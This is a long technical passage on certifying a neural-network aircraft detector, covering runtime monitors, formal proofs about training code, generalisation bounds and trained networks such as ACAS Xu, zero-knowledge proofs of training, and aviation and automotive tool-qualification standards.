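Some engineers hope a simple, trusted monitor could make up for a network that nobody has fully verified. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system that follows a runway's centre line and stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it has strayed too far, if the network's output differs from that of an ordinary vision program, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unlike its training data. The system's developers didn't trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

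The detector has no equally simple fallback. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and nobody can write a simple monitor for missed helicopters, for the same reason that nobody can write a result checker for the detector. Cima and colleagues conclude that if a monitor has to be very complex, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the detector instead. Even a perfect monitor would only report that the detector had failed, which is little use to a pilot who needs to know where the other aircraft is. Cima and colleagues still consider detecting unfamiliar pictures essential, and they want the network, the tracker and the monitor together to meet a high level of assurance.

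A monitor that checks one picture at a time also misses changes in how often each condition occurs. In the earlier example, haze rises from 5 to 15 per cent of tiles and the error rate doubles, although every hazy tile looks familiar. To detect such a change, the operator has to record the conditions over many flights and compare their shares with those in the test data. This does not require labelling the aircraft in the pictures, and the team can use the records to update the weights in the operational profile.

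## What a correctness proof would establish instead

Test tiles and flight records are samples, so they support claims about averages, whereas a correctness proof covers every input the specification permits. The guarantee a team gives up by going without a proof depends on which program the proof would cover and what the specification would require. In machine learning, researchers have proved that training code computes the right gradients, that a statistical bound applies to a trained model, that a finished network has a stated property, and that a particular training run took place.

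### Proving the training code

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, a training system with a proof that its gradients are correct. Certigrad is written in Lean, a proof assistant where people can write software, state theorems about it and build proofs that a computer checks.

Their introductory example is the gradient of the function $\ln(1+e^x)$. Suppose a programmer writes $1/(1+e^x)$. At $x = 2$ this gives 0.12, but the right answer is 0.88. When the programmer tries to prove the code correct, Lean reduces the claim to

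$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false except at $x = 0$. The right-hand side is what the program should have returned, so the failed proof also shows how to correct the code.

Certigrad trains models that make random choices, so it can only estimate the gradient from samples. Its main theorem is that the estimates are right on average. For a model $g$ with parameters $\theta$ and randomly generated values $X$,

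$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{bprop}$ is the program's backward pass and $\mathrm{cost}$ is the loss. The theorem applies to every model that meets certain preconditions, for example that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. Selsam and colleagues discovered some of these preconditions only while attempting the proof. They also found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

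They then trained a small network with two layers for compressing pictures of handwritten digits and two for reconstructing them. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, but each pass over the data took 7 per cent longer. The proof adds no running time, because Lean checks it once, during development.

The theorem concerns real numbers of unlimited precision. To run the system, Selsam and colleagues replaced these with floating-point numbers and used an existing matrix library, Eigen, which they did not prove correct. A proof of this kind could catch the averaging mistake in gradient accumulation if the specification defined the loss over the whole batch, but it would not catch the fault that froze weights in Amazon's training run, because rounding erased updates that may have been correct. Certigrad also ran on two CPU cores, so the proof doesn't cover the GPU libraries and drivers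 that make up much of the detector's learning environment.

*TorchLean* (2026) extends the approach to PyTorch-style models, optimisers, data loaders and training loops. It translates supported programs into a graph with an exact mathematical meaning, and checks results from outside tools against that graph. This matters because a proof about a network with the wrong padding at the edges of an image "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

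### Proving the bound

Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, leave the training software unproved and prove the generalisation bound instead. Their system, MLCERT, uses another proof assistant, Coq. It treats training as an unknown function that takes in a dataset and returns weights. If the weights occupy $b$ bits and the training data contain $n$ independent examples, then

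$$P\big(A_{\text{out}} + \varepsilon < A(D)\big) \;\le\; 2^b e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n},$$

where $A(D)$ is the accuracy on the training data and $A_{\text{out}}$ is the expected accuracy on new inputs. This is essentially the compression bound with a fixed file format, so Coq has checked a version of premise 1. A second theorem covers separate test data and drops the factor $2^b$.

Bagnall and Stewart trained two networks in TensorFlow to recognise handwritten digits, each with one hidden layer of ten units. They used 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images, and allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that a bound would fail.

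| Weights | Size | Accuracy on test data | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit integers | 15,944 bits | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit floating point | 127,104 bits | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its guarantee from the training data is much weaker because it has eight times as many bits. With test data, both networks lose only 1.6 percentage points because the guarantee no longer depends on the model's size.

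Checking a bound by computer doesn't make it tighter. For a network as large as the detector, the first theorem, like the compression bound, needs far more training tiles than anyone could collect. The second theorem applies to a network of any size without a new proof.

Anyone who relies on these results still has to trust Coq's checker, two textbook inequalities that Bagnall and Stewart took as axioms, and their assumptions about floating-point arithmetic. A small unproved program fed the images to the networks and counted the right answers, and a script averaged the counts, so premise 2 is still not established. Like premise 4, the theorems also assume that the examples are independent and come from an unchanged distribution.

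Other projects have formalised more of learning theory in proof assistants. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) covers bounds that depend on how well a class of models can fit random labels. These bounds also work for infinite classes. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers a classifier that compares one number with a threshold. Suppose a true threshold exists, and the learner picks the highest value labelled "yes". Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if all $n$ examples miss a region of probability $\varepsilon$ just below the true threshold, and the probability of this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With 299 examples, the error is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Unlike MLCERT's theorems, this result guarantees that the learner will return a good model, but only because it assumes that a perfect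 one exists in a very simple class.

### Proving a property of the finished network

The best-known proofs about trained networks concern ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original lookup table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics, so engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each has about 13,000 weights, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022).

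In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One is that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. To prove this, a verifier searches for an input that meets those conditions but leads to any other advice. If it rules out every such input, the property holds. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the mistake.

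The difficulty comes from the 300 ReLU units in each network. A unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, and once the case is fixed, the unit is a linear equation. Trying every combination would mean solving $2^{300}$ linear problems, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex starts with the linear equations and temporarily allows the units' inputs and outputs to violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the range of other values. If the value entering a unit must lie between 0.2 and 3, for example, the unit always passes it on and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

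Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of network and property. They obtained proofs for 130, found counterexamples for 36, and ran out of time on five. Checking the strong-right-turn property took 5.4 hours. In one counterexample, a network's output differed from the lookup table when the aircraft were far apart vertically, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The other 35 concerned a property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was too strict.

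Giving a good advisory at each moment doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines network verification with an analysis of how the aircraft can move, and verifies the safety of two example systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

The tools have become much faster. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compared the times that tools needed to prove one property of one ACAS Xu network on a single processor core. Reluplex took 366 seconds, its successor Marabou took 54, and a method based on the geometry of the network's linear regions took 17. Eight teams entered an annual competition for such tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen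 and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The 2026 benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless call neural network verification an open problem. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

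For the detector, the larger obstacle is the specification. "Near and approaching from the left" is a range of distances and angles. Nobody can describe every picture of a helicopter in terms of pixel values, which is also why nobody can write a result checker for the detector. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same for every picture close to a given one:

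$$\hat f(x') = \hat f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

If each of a tile's 786,432 colour values may change by one level in either direction, the number of pictures that one such proof can cover has about 375,000 digits. But the proof probably won't cover the next frame from the camera, because an aircraft that has moved by a single pixel changes the values along its edges by far more than one level. And if the detector misses the aircraft in the original tile, the proof establishes that the detector also misses it in every altered version the proof covers.

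### Proving that a training run took place

A trainer can prove cryptographically that they carried out a particular training run. They first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof then shows an auditor that the committed weights result from the declared training steps. If a faulty GPU had corrupted a gradient, the proof would fail. Certigrad's theorem can't detect such a fault because it covers the program, not a particular execution of it.

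Proving time depends heavily on the system. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, so a million steps would take up to 11.6 days. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite another system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11, or more than 28 years for a million steps. They consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass in the training of a large language model.

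Liang and colleagues therefore propose proving how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a metric and a range of acceptable scores, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that commitment. The trainer then runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score. Generating the proof for the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with 13 billion. The auditor needs less than half a second to check it.

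EASA and Daedalean proposed the same change, from examining training to measuring its result. The trainer also fixes the model before the auditor chooses the test data, which satisfies the main condition of the test-set bound. The auditor would still have to draw the texts at random from the right distribution. The proof covers a copy of the model with integer weights, so the measurement applies to that copy. An aviation authority that can inspect a manufacturer's files in confidence has less need for the cryptography, but it could adopt the same order of steps.

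A certificate can also concern a quantity that gives little information about how a model performs on new data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proves the value of a metric computed from the weights and the training data. The metric's designers regard it as evidence of generalisation but do not claim to prove its link to the true generalisation gap.

### Correct learners and safe models

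| Subject of the proof | What it establishes | What a team must still trust | Largest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code (Certigrad) | The gradients are right on average, for every model that meets the preconditions | Specification, floating-point arithmetic, matrix library, data | Small network for handwritten digits |
| Generalisation bound (MLCERT) | The limit holds however training produced the weights | Data, scoring program | Digit classifier of 127,104 bits |
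| Finished network (Reluplex) | A property holds for every input in a region | Specification, arithmetic of the verifier and the chip | 45 networks of about 13,000 weights; later tools attempt far larger ones |
| Training run (zkDL) | The declared steps produced these weights | Declared procedure, data, cryptographic assumptions | Network of 10 million weights |

Only a proof about the finished network would directly describe how the detector behaves on a particular kind of input. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained came from the same training code but behaved differently on distorted pictures. A proof of that code would apply equally to all of them, so a team couldn't use it to determine which was safe.

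Conversely, a faulty learner can return a safe model. A program that ignores its training data and always returns the weights of a good detector is broken as a learner, but the detector it returns is as good as before. Since a correct learner can also return a dangerous model, the learner's correctness and the model's safety have to be established separately.

There are two ways to connect them. The first is to prove that the learner usually returns a good model, as has been done for decision stumps. For the detector, this would require an assumption about the world that nobody can prove, such as that some network of the chosen structure recognises every aircraft. The second is to let the learner return a model only after a verifier has accepted it. The guarantee then comes from the verifier, and the rest of the learner may still be faulty.

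A team that drops the proof of the learning software loses a result that would apply to every future training run, whereas each new model needs its own test. The proof would also save some of the months that training faults can waste, and it could support the prior confidence an assessor uses in conservative Bayesian inference. However, it would not establish an upper limit on how often the present detector misses a helicopter.

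### Rare inputs

A proof about the model itself is harder to replace. Before Katz and colleagues' work, engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Suppose a network gives dangerous advice in one encounter in 100 million. The tests would miss the fault with probability

$$(1-10^{-8})^{1{,}500{,}000} \;\approx\; 98.5\%.$$

A verifier that covers the region finds the fault or proves that it is absent, even if aircraft rarely enter it. Because the result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, it also stays valid if traffic patterns change, whereas a test-set bound would need new data.

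One argument for testing is that a verifier checks only the properties somebody has written down. The detector's most dangerous rare inputs may be pictures that nobody has imagined, and a random sample has some chance of including them. This argument is strong for a camera but weak for ACAS Xu, where each network receives the encounter as five numbers and engineers can state many of the dangerous combinations.

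### Whether a proof can justify trust in a program

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people could not come to trust proofs of programs as they trust mathematical proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use the result in other work. A proof that a program is correct is usually long and tedious, so hardly anyone will read it. The three added that real programs change constantly, and that their specifications can be as long and complicated as the programs themselves.

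The best answer is that a computer can now check the proof. Lean produces a complete record of each proof, which a small separate program checks, and many developers have examined that program. Selsam and colleagues conclude that people can trust a proof without understanding why it is correct. The history of the four-colour theorem supports them. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap in it, whereas Georges Gonthier wrote his later proof in Coq, which checks every step.

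But a checker can't tell whether people chose the right axioms and specification. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming $x/x = 1$ without excluding $x = 0$. If dividing by zero gives some number, that assumption leads to

$$0 = 0\cdot 1 = 0\cdot\frac{0}{0} = \frac{0\cdot 0}{0} = \frac{0}{0} = 1,$$

and from $0 = 1$ a proof assistant can derive any theorem at all, including that a faulty program is correct. The overly strict ACAS Xu rule is a real example of a doubtful specification. People still have to discuss these things and correct each other, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said, but a specification and a few axioms are much shorter than a full proof.

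James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because the machine does whatever its definition prescribes. A physical computer may not match the definition, and only observation can show whether it does, so no proof can guarantee what happens when the program runs on one.

Neural-network verifiers have had this problem, as the attacks that exploited rounding in verified networks showed. It also affects how the competition judges entries. To allow for rounding, earlier rules accepted a counterexample whose input was slightly outside the stated limits. One tool could then prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the limits exactly and ran each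 network in a fixed version of one program. A counterexample whose output satisfied the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned points but did not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed program also rounds, so in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the implementation.

Defenders of proof can accept Fetzer's premise, because they claim only that the program has the property if the chip follows its instruction set. Engineers can test that condition with every program that runs on the chip, so they have far more evidence for it than for the correctness of any single program. The direct route also depends on observation, since premise 3 requires the chip to behave in flight as it did in the test. Fetzer's argument shows that proof doesn't remove the need for testing, but it gives no reason to prefer testing alone.

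### Trust in a record of success

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the fact that nobody can follow every step of a large computation. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. A short program that prints a greeting need not be opaque to someone who knows the hardware, but training the detector is opaque to everyone because it involves far more calculations than a person could check in a lifetime.

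Nobody could trust such results if trust required checking every step. Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, which adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces mostly true results. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If the machine reliably makes good coffee, the next cup will probably be good, whether or not the customer understands the machine.

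Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations but think much of their account extends to other uses of computers. They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- Verification and validation, which check the program against its mathematical model and the results against measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although one predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill.
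- The history of earlier successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence on its own.

The direct route fits computational reliabilism well. It improves on the account in one respect, since Durán and Formanek can't say how much reliability each source provides, while a test-set bound gives a number. Proof also fits, because they count formal methods as part of verification, and they rank verification and validation above expert knowledge because the first two rest on mathematics. An engineer who accepts computational reliabilism therefore has no reason to refuse a proof when one is available.

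"Mostly true" is also a low standard for an aircraft, since even the detector that missed half of all aircraft on a collision course would meet it. A reliabilist can answer by demanding a higher success rate and measuring it separately for the dangerous cases. But someone has to decide which cases to group together. The detector may have an excellent record over all flights, a poor record over snow, and no record for helicopters over snow at sunrise. The same process therefore looks reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly one describes it, which philosophers call the generality problem. A proof about a region of inputs avoids this problem because it covers each input in the region individually.

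The reliabilist's best reply is that people trust proofs for the same kind of reason. Few engineers have read the code of Lean's checker. They rely on it because experts have examined it and it has a good record. Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to think that each method in a chain of justification is reliable, and admit that they can't say where the chain ends. An engineer who trusts a proof also has to stop asking for reasons at some point, but can stop at a small program that has checked thousands of unrelated proofs, while the detector's record consists of results on its own test tiles.

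## What certification rules accept

Aviation engineers have long relied on programs that nobody has proved correct, such as compilers and test tools. DO-178C, the airborne-software standard, requires a tool to be qualified only if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. The generalisation argument depends on the second condition. If measuring the inference model's errors counts as verifying the output of training, the learning environment needs no qualification.

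### What qualification would involve

The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on what a fault in the tool could do and on the level of the airborne software. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
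|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | It automates a check, and its result also justifies reducing another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | It could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The learning environment looks like a criterion 1 tool, because the weights it produces become part of the airborne software. TQL-1 requires development evidence from the tool's makers comparable to that for level A software. TQL-3 requires less, but the team would still need documents that only the makers could supply. The makers of the closed libraries and drivers have no obligation to provide them, and the thousands of people who contributed to the open frameworks did not write such requirements first. Qualification may therefore be impossible in practice,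 however much the team is willing to spend.

TQL-5 is much easier to reach. The team states what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it where the team uses it, without evidence from the makers about how they developed it. A scoring program that only counts mistakes meets criterion 3. On the direct route, the team also uses the count to justify not examining the training software, so an assessor might apply criterion 2 instead. At levels C and D, both criteria lead to TQL-5. For a level C detector, the team would qualify a short script to TQL-5 instead of qualifying the whole learning environment to TQL-3.

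The converter and the model compiler also meet criterion 1, since they produce what the aircraft's chip executes. But the team can compare their output with the exported graph.

### Whether a test verifies the output

DO-178C's chapter on verification covers reviews, analyses and tests, and how much of it applies depends on the software level. At level D, developers mainly have to test the finished program against its high-level requirements. A test-set measurement can serve as this test if the requirement is statistical, for example that the detector gets at most 5 per cent of tiles wrong in its operating domain. The quantised detector, with 60 mistakes in 2,000 tiles, meets that requirement at 99 per cent confidence. For a level D function, there is a good case that testing verifies the output of training in the standard's sense.

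At level C, developers must also review the code and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. Their tests must execute every statement, because a statement that no test reaches may hide unintended behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this measure is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case, such as one picture of an empty sky for the detector, can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage.

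Treating the weights as data doesn't solve the problem. DO-178C requires each value in a data file loaded separately from the program to be correct, but a learned weight has no correct value to compare it with.

Tests of conventional software are also samples, since nobody runs the tracker on every possible track. But a reviewer can read the statement that suppresses detections below a certain height and see that all lower heights take the same branch, so one test can represent that whole range. Nobody can read the detector's weights this way, so its test supports only a claim about average performance.

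In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, but tools whose outputs people rely on without such verification do. The paper is about AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their work, so it does not settle the status of training software. By the same principle, though, a test on separate flights by an outside organisation would be independent but not full verification, because it verifies only the model's average error, with a stated confidence. A team that claims anything else about the model based on how it was trained still needs evidence about the learning software.

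### The rule for road vehicles

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which requires them to assess whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could, they must also assess how likely another development step is to prevent or catch the error.

| Could the tool cause or miss an error? | Confidence that another step prevents or catches it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
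|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Needed, with stronger methods for the most critical functions |

A team can qualify a tool by citing its record in earlier projects, assessing how its makers developed it, validating it against requirements, or showing that its makers followed a safety standard. For TCL3 tools in the most critical functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two more strongly.

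This rule suits the generalisation argument better than DO-178C does, because it counts any later step that would catch the error. Suppose wrong gradient code raises the detector's true error rate to 8 per cent, and the team will accept at most 77 mistakes in 2,000 tiles. The expected number of mistakes is 160, so the test will almost certainly catch the fault. But if a fault makes the detector miss one rare kind of aircraft, which appears in one tile in 10,000, even a test on 20,000 tiles would contain only about two examples and give almost no confidence of catching the fault. A cautious team would have to classify the learning environment by this second fault. A separate test on that kind of aircraft would help with this weakness, which qualifying the software would not remove.

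In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262. It covers safety requirements for learned components, the life cycle of their data, the argument that they are safe, and monitoring in service. It also has a chapter on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. Car makers can use that chapter to justify their confidence in PyTorch specifically, with evidence in proportion to the harm a fault in it could do.

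### How EASA treats the learning environment

Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe objective LM-03 of EASA's 2024 concept paper. It requires the applicant to identify the hardware and libraries used for training, which must be, "if certification credit is claimed, qualified accordingly". An applicant claims credit by using a tool or its results as evidence in the certification. Bezzecchi and his colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the learning environment and concentrate on the frozen inference model.

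This is close to the direct route. Other parts of the guidance correspond to its premises:

| Premise | Related guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|
| 1: the bound covers the model | Quantifiable generalisation bounds (LM-04) |
| 2: separate data, correct error | Performance measured on independent datasets (LM-02 and LM-05) |
| 3: same behaviour in service | Transformations must not degrade the model (LM-06); a change of platform requires an impact analysis |
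| 4: representative data, relevant metric | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled data (DM-07 and DM-08); suitable metrics |
| 5: a tight enough bound | Performance targets; initially, no learned parts at the two highest assurance levels |

The guidance is stricter than the generalisation argument in two ways. It calls for applicants to document the whole path from raw data to the delivered model, so that engineers can trace an anomaly to its cause. It also calls for them to qualify the training tools if they want to claim that training reliably produces a safe model. An assessor who used conservative Bayesian inference and gave credit for careful training would be relying on that claim, so the tools would still need to be qualified.

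For LM-04, applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. MLEAP's results for deep networks were inconclusive, so applicants will probably have to derive the generalisation bound from a test set.

None of this is binding law. EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can refer to the paper in individual certification projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has already done so with several manufacturers.

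EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It drafted them in response to the EU's AI Act, as a general framework that it can extend from one area of aviation to another. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the responses were still outstanding in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

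EASA (2026) released another draft of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI. It also covers advanced automation, where a person may be present only remotely or not at all. The version of the detector that advises a pilot fits the 2024 guidance, but the version that feeds an autonomous flight computer may need the 2026 additions.

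### The draft industry standard

The joint EUROCAE and SAE working group presented a draft of ED-324/ARP6983 to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled data before entering service and then stay fixed. The highest level it covers is C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B.

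The draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent". For the detector, the constituent could include the software that normalises the colours and cuts the tiles. The team would then test that software together with the network.

The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These descriptions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A detector that gets 3 per cent of tiles wrong could then count as correct, although it could not pass a correctness proof.

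According to Valot and colleagues, the draft and EASA's concept paper both require evidence that the model keeps its trained performance when it moves to the inference environment on the aircraft. Valot and colleagues distinguish the trained model from an unambiguous description of it, which the implementers must replicate. This is a form of the carry-over route, with the description corresponding to a compiler's source program.

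The final standard's requirements for training tools are not settled. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the group planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due six months later.

### Attempts at low criticality

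In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021), Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel argued that a learned system can meet every level D objective in the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how the team develops it. This is plausible because level D requires little inspection of the program's internal structure. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues extended the approach to level C for a system that detects and reads airport signs. They used two dissimilar neural networks and added data-management techniques specific to machine learning. Both papers show how an applicant might argue for certification, but neither describes a certified product.

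The FAA, which prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, has gone further with a real applicant, Collins Aerospace. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the project, in which a small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, the training data, the tools and settings, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records an agreed way of showing compliance for a novel design.

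The altitude function is a much easier case than the aircraft detector. Engineers can calculate the right answers with an existing conventional algorithm, so they can run millions of comparisons without paying anyone to label pictures. They can also choose unusual combinations of weight, wind and temperature, which are much easier to specify than unusual pictures.

It is less clear whether any authority has certified a learned function for service. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. Neither source confirms that EASA issued a certificate. In its issue paper, the FAA approved a method of compliance, which is a step before certification.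 *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Failure rates and assurance levels

Regulators set numerical limits for failures of aircraft systems, but they treat software differently. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits and the corresponding software levels are:

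| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | D |

The catastrophic limit comes from a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

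$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

Failure probabilities work well for parts that wear out, because engineers can measure how often a pump fails and calculate the chance that two fail on the same flight. A software fault, however, causes the same error whenever the same conditions arise. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to a software level, and safety engineers may not use "level A" in their calculations as if it meant $10^{-9}$. The level determines how much planning, review and testing the developers have to do.

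The detector has a measured error rate, which fits neither scheme. With a limit of 4 per cent per tile and 324 tiles a second, it may make up to 47,000 mistakes an hour. Comparing this rate with $10^{-5}$ per hour would be pointless, because nearly all the mistakes are harmless and the tracker removes many of them. An assurance level isn't enough either, because developers could follow every procedure and still produce a detector that misses too many helicopters.

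The detector is best compared to a sensor such as a radar, which misses some targets even when it works exactly as designed. Engineers include the radar's detection rate in the safety assessment. The detector similarly needs a measured performance figure for expected mistakes, together with an assurance level for development faults such as a label decoder that drops small aircraft. Most conventional software needs no such figure, but the detector needs one because its task is to find aircraft in pictures. A hand-written program for the same task would also miss some aircraft, and its developers would have to measure how many.

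### What the rest of the system contributes

A safety assessment sets limits for the whole aircraft, so the network's share depends on what else stands between a mistake and an accident. Suppose another aircraft appears on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, and the assessment allows the aircraft to fail to avoid it at most $10^{-7}$ times per hour. All the safeguards together may then fail in one encounter in 1,000. If the existing equipment and the pilot's own lookout deal with 95 per cent of encounters, the detector and tracker may fail in

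$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-4} \times 0.05} = 2\%$$

of the rest. A limit of one in ten million per hour has become one in fifty per encounter, which a few hundred test encounters could support.

But the 2 per cent applies only to the encounters that the other safeguards miss. The existing equipment fails when the other aircraft lacks a matching device. Such aircraft may often be gliders or drones, which are small and hard for both the pilot and the camera to see. The team therefore has to measure the detector on these encounters, because its average over all traffic would be misleading.

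Tracking over several frames can compensate for a poor detector if the detector's misses are independent. Suppose an aircraft is in view for 20 seconds, or 120 frames, before it is too late to turn, and the tracker needs five detections in a row. If the detector misses 30 per cent of frames independently, the tracker fails in only about one encounter in 8,000. But if the detector never detects the aircraft in 2 per cent of encounters because conditions are too bad, the tracker fails in all of them, and those encounters alone use up the whole allowance.

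The same problem affects redundant networks. If two networks each get 3 per cent of tiles wrong independently, both are wrong on 0.09 per cent. Suppose instead that both always fail on the hardest 1 per cent of tiles, while their remaining mistakes are independent. Each network still has an error rate of 3 per cent, but both are wrong on 1.04 per cent of tiles, more than ten times as many. To estimate the joint error rate, a team can test the pair as a single model and count the tiles that both networks get wrong. If there are 21 in 2,000, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.7 per cent on the joint error rate at 99 per cent confidence.

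A system that reports an aircraft when either of its two networks finds one will miss fewer aircraft, but it will produce the false alarms of both networks. Requiring the networks to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. This suits a sign reader better than an aircraft detector, because a pilot who gets no reading can still look at the sign.

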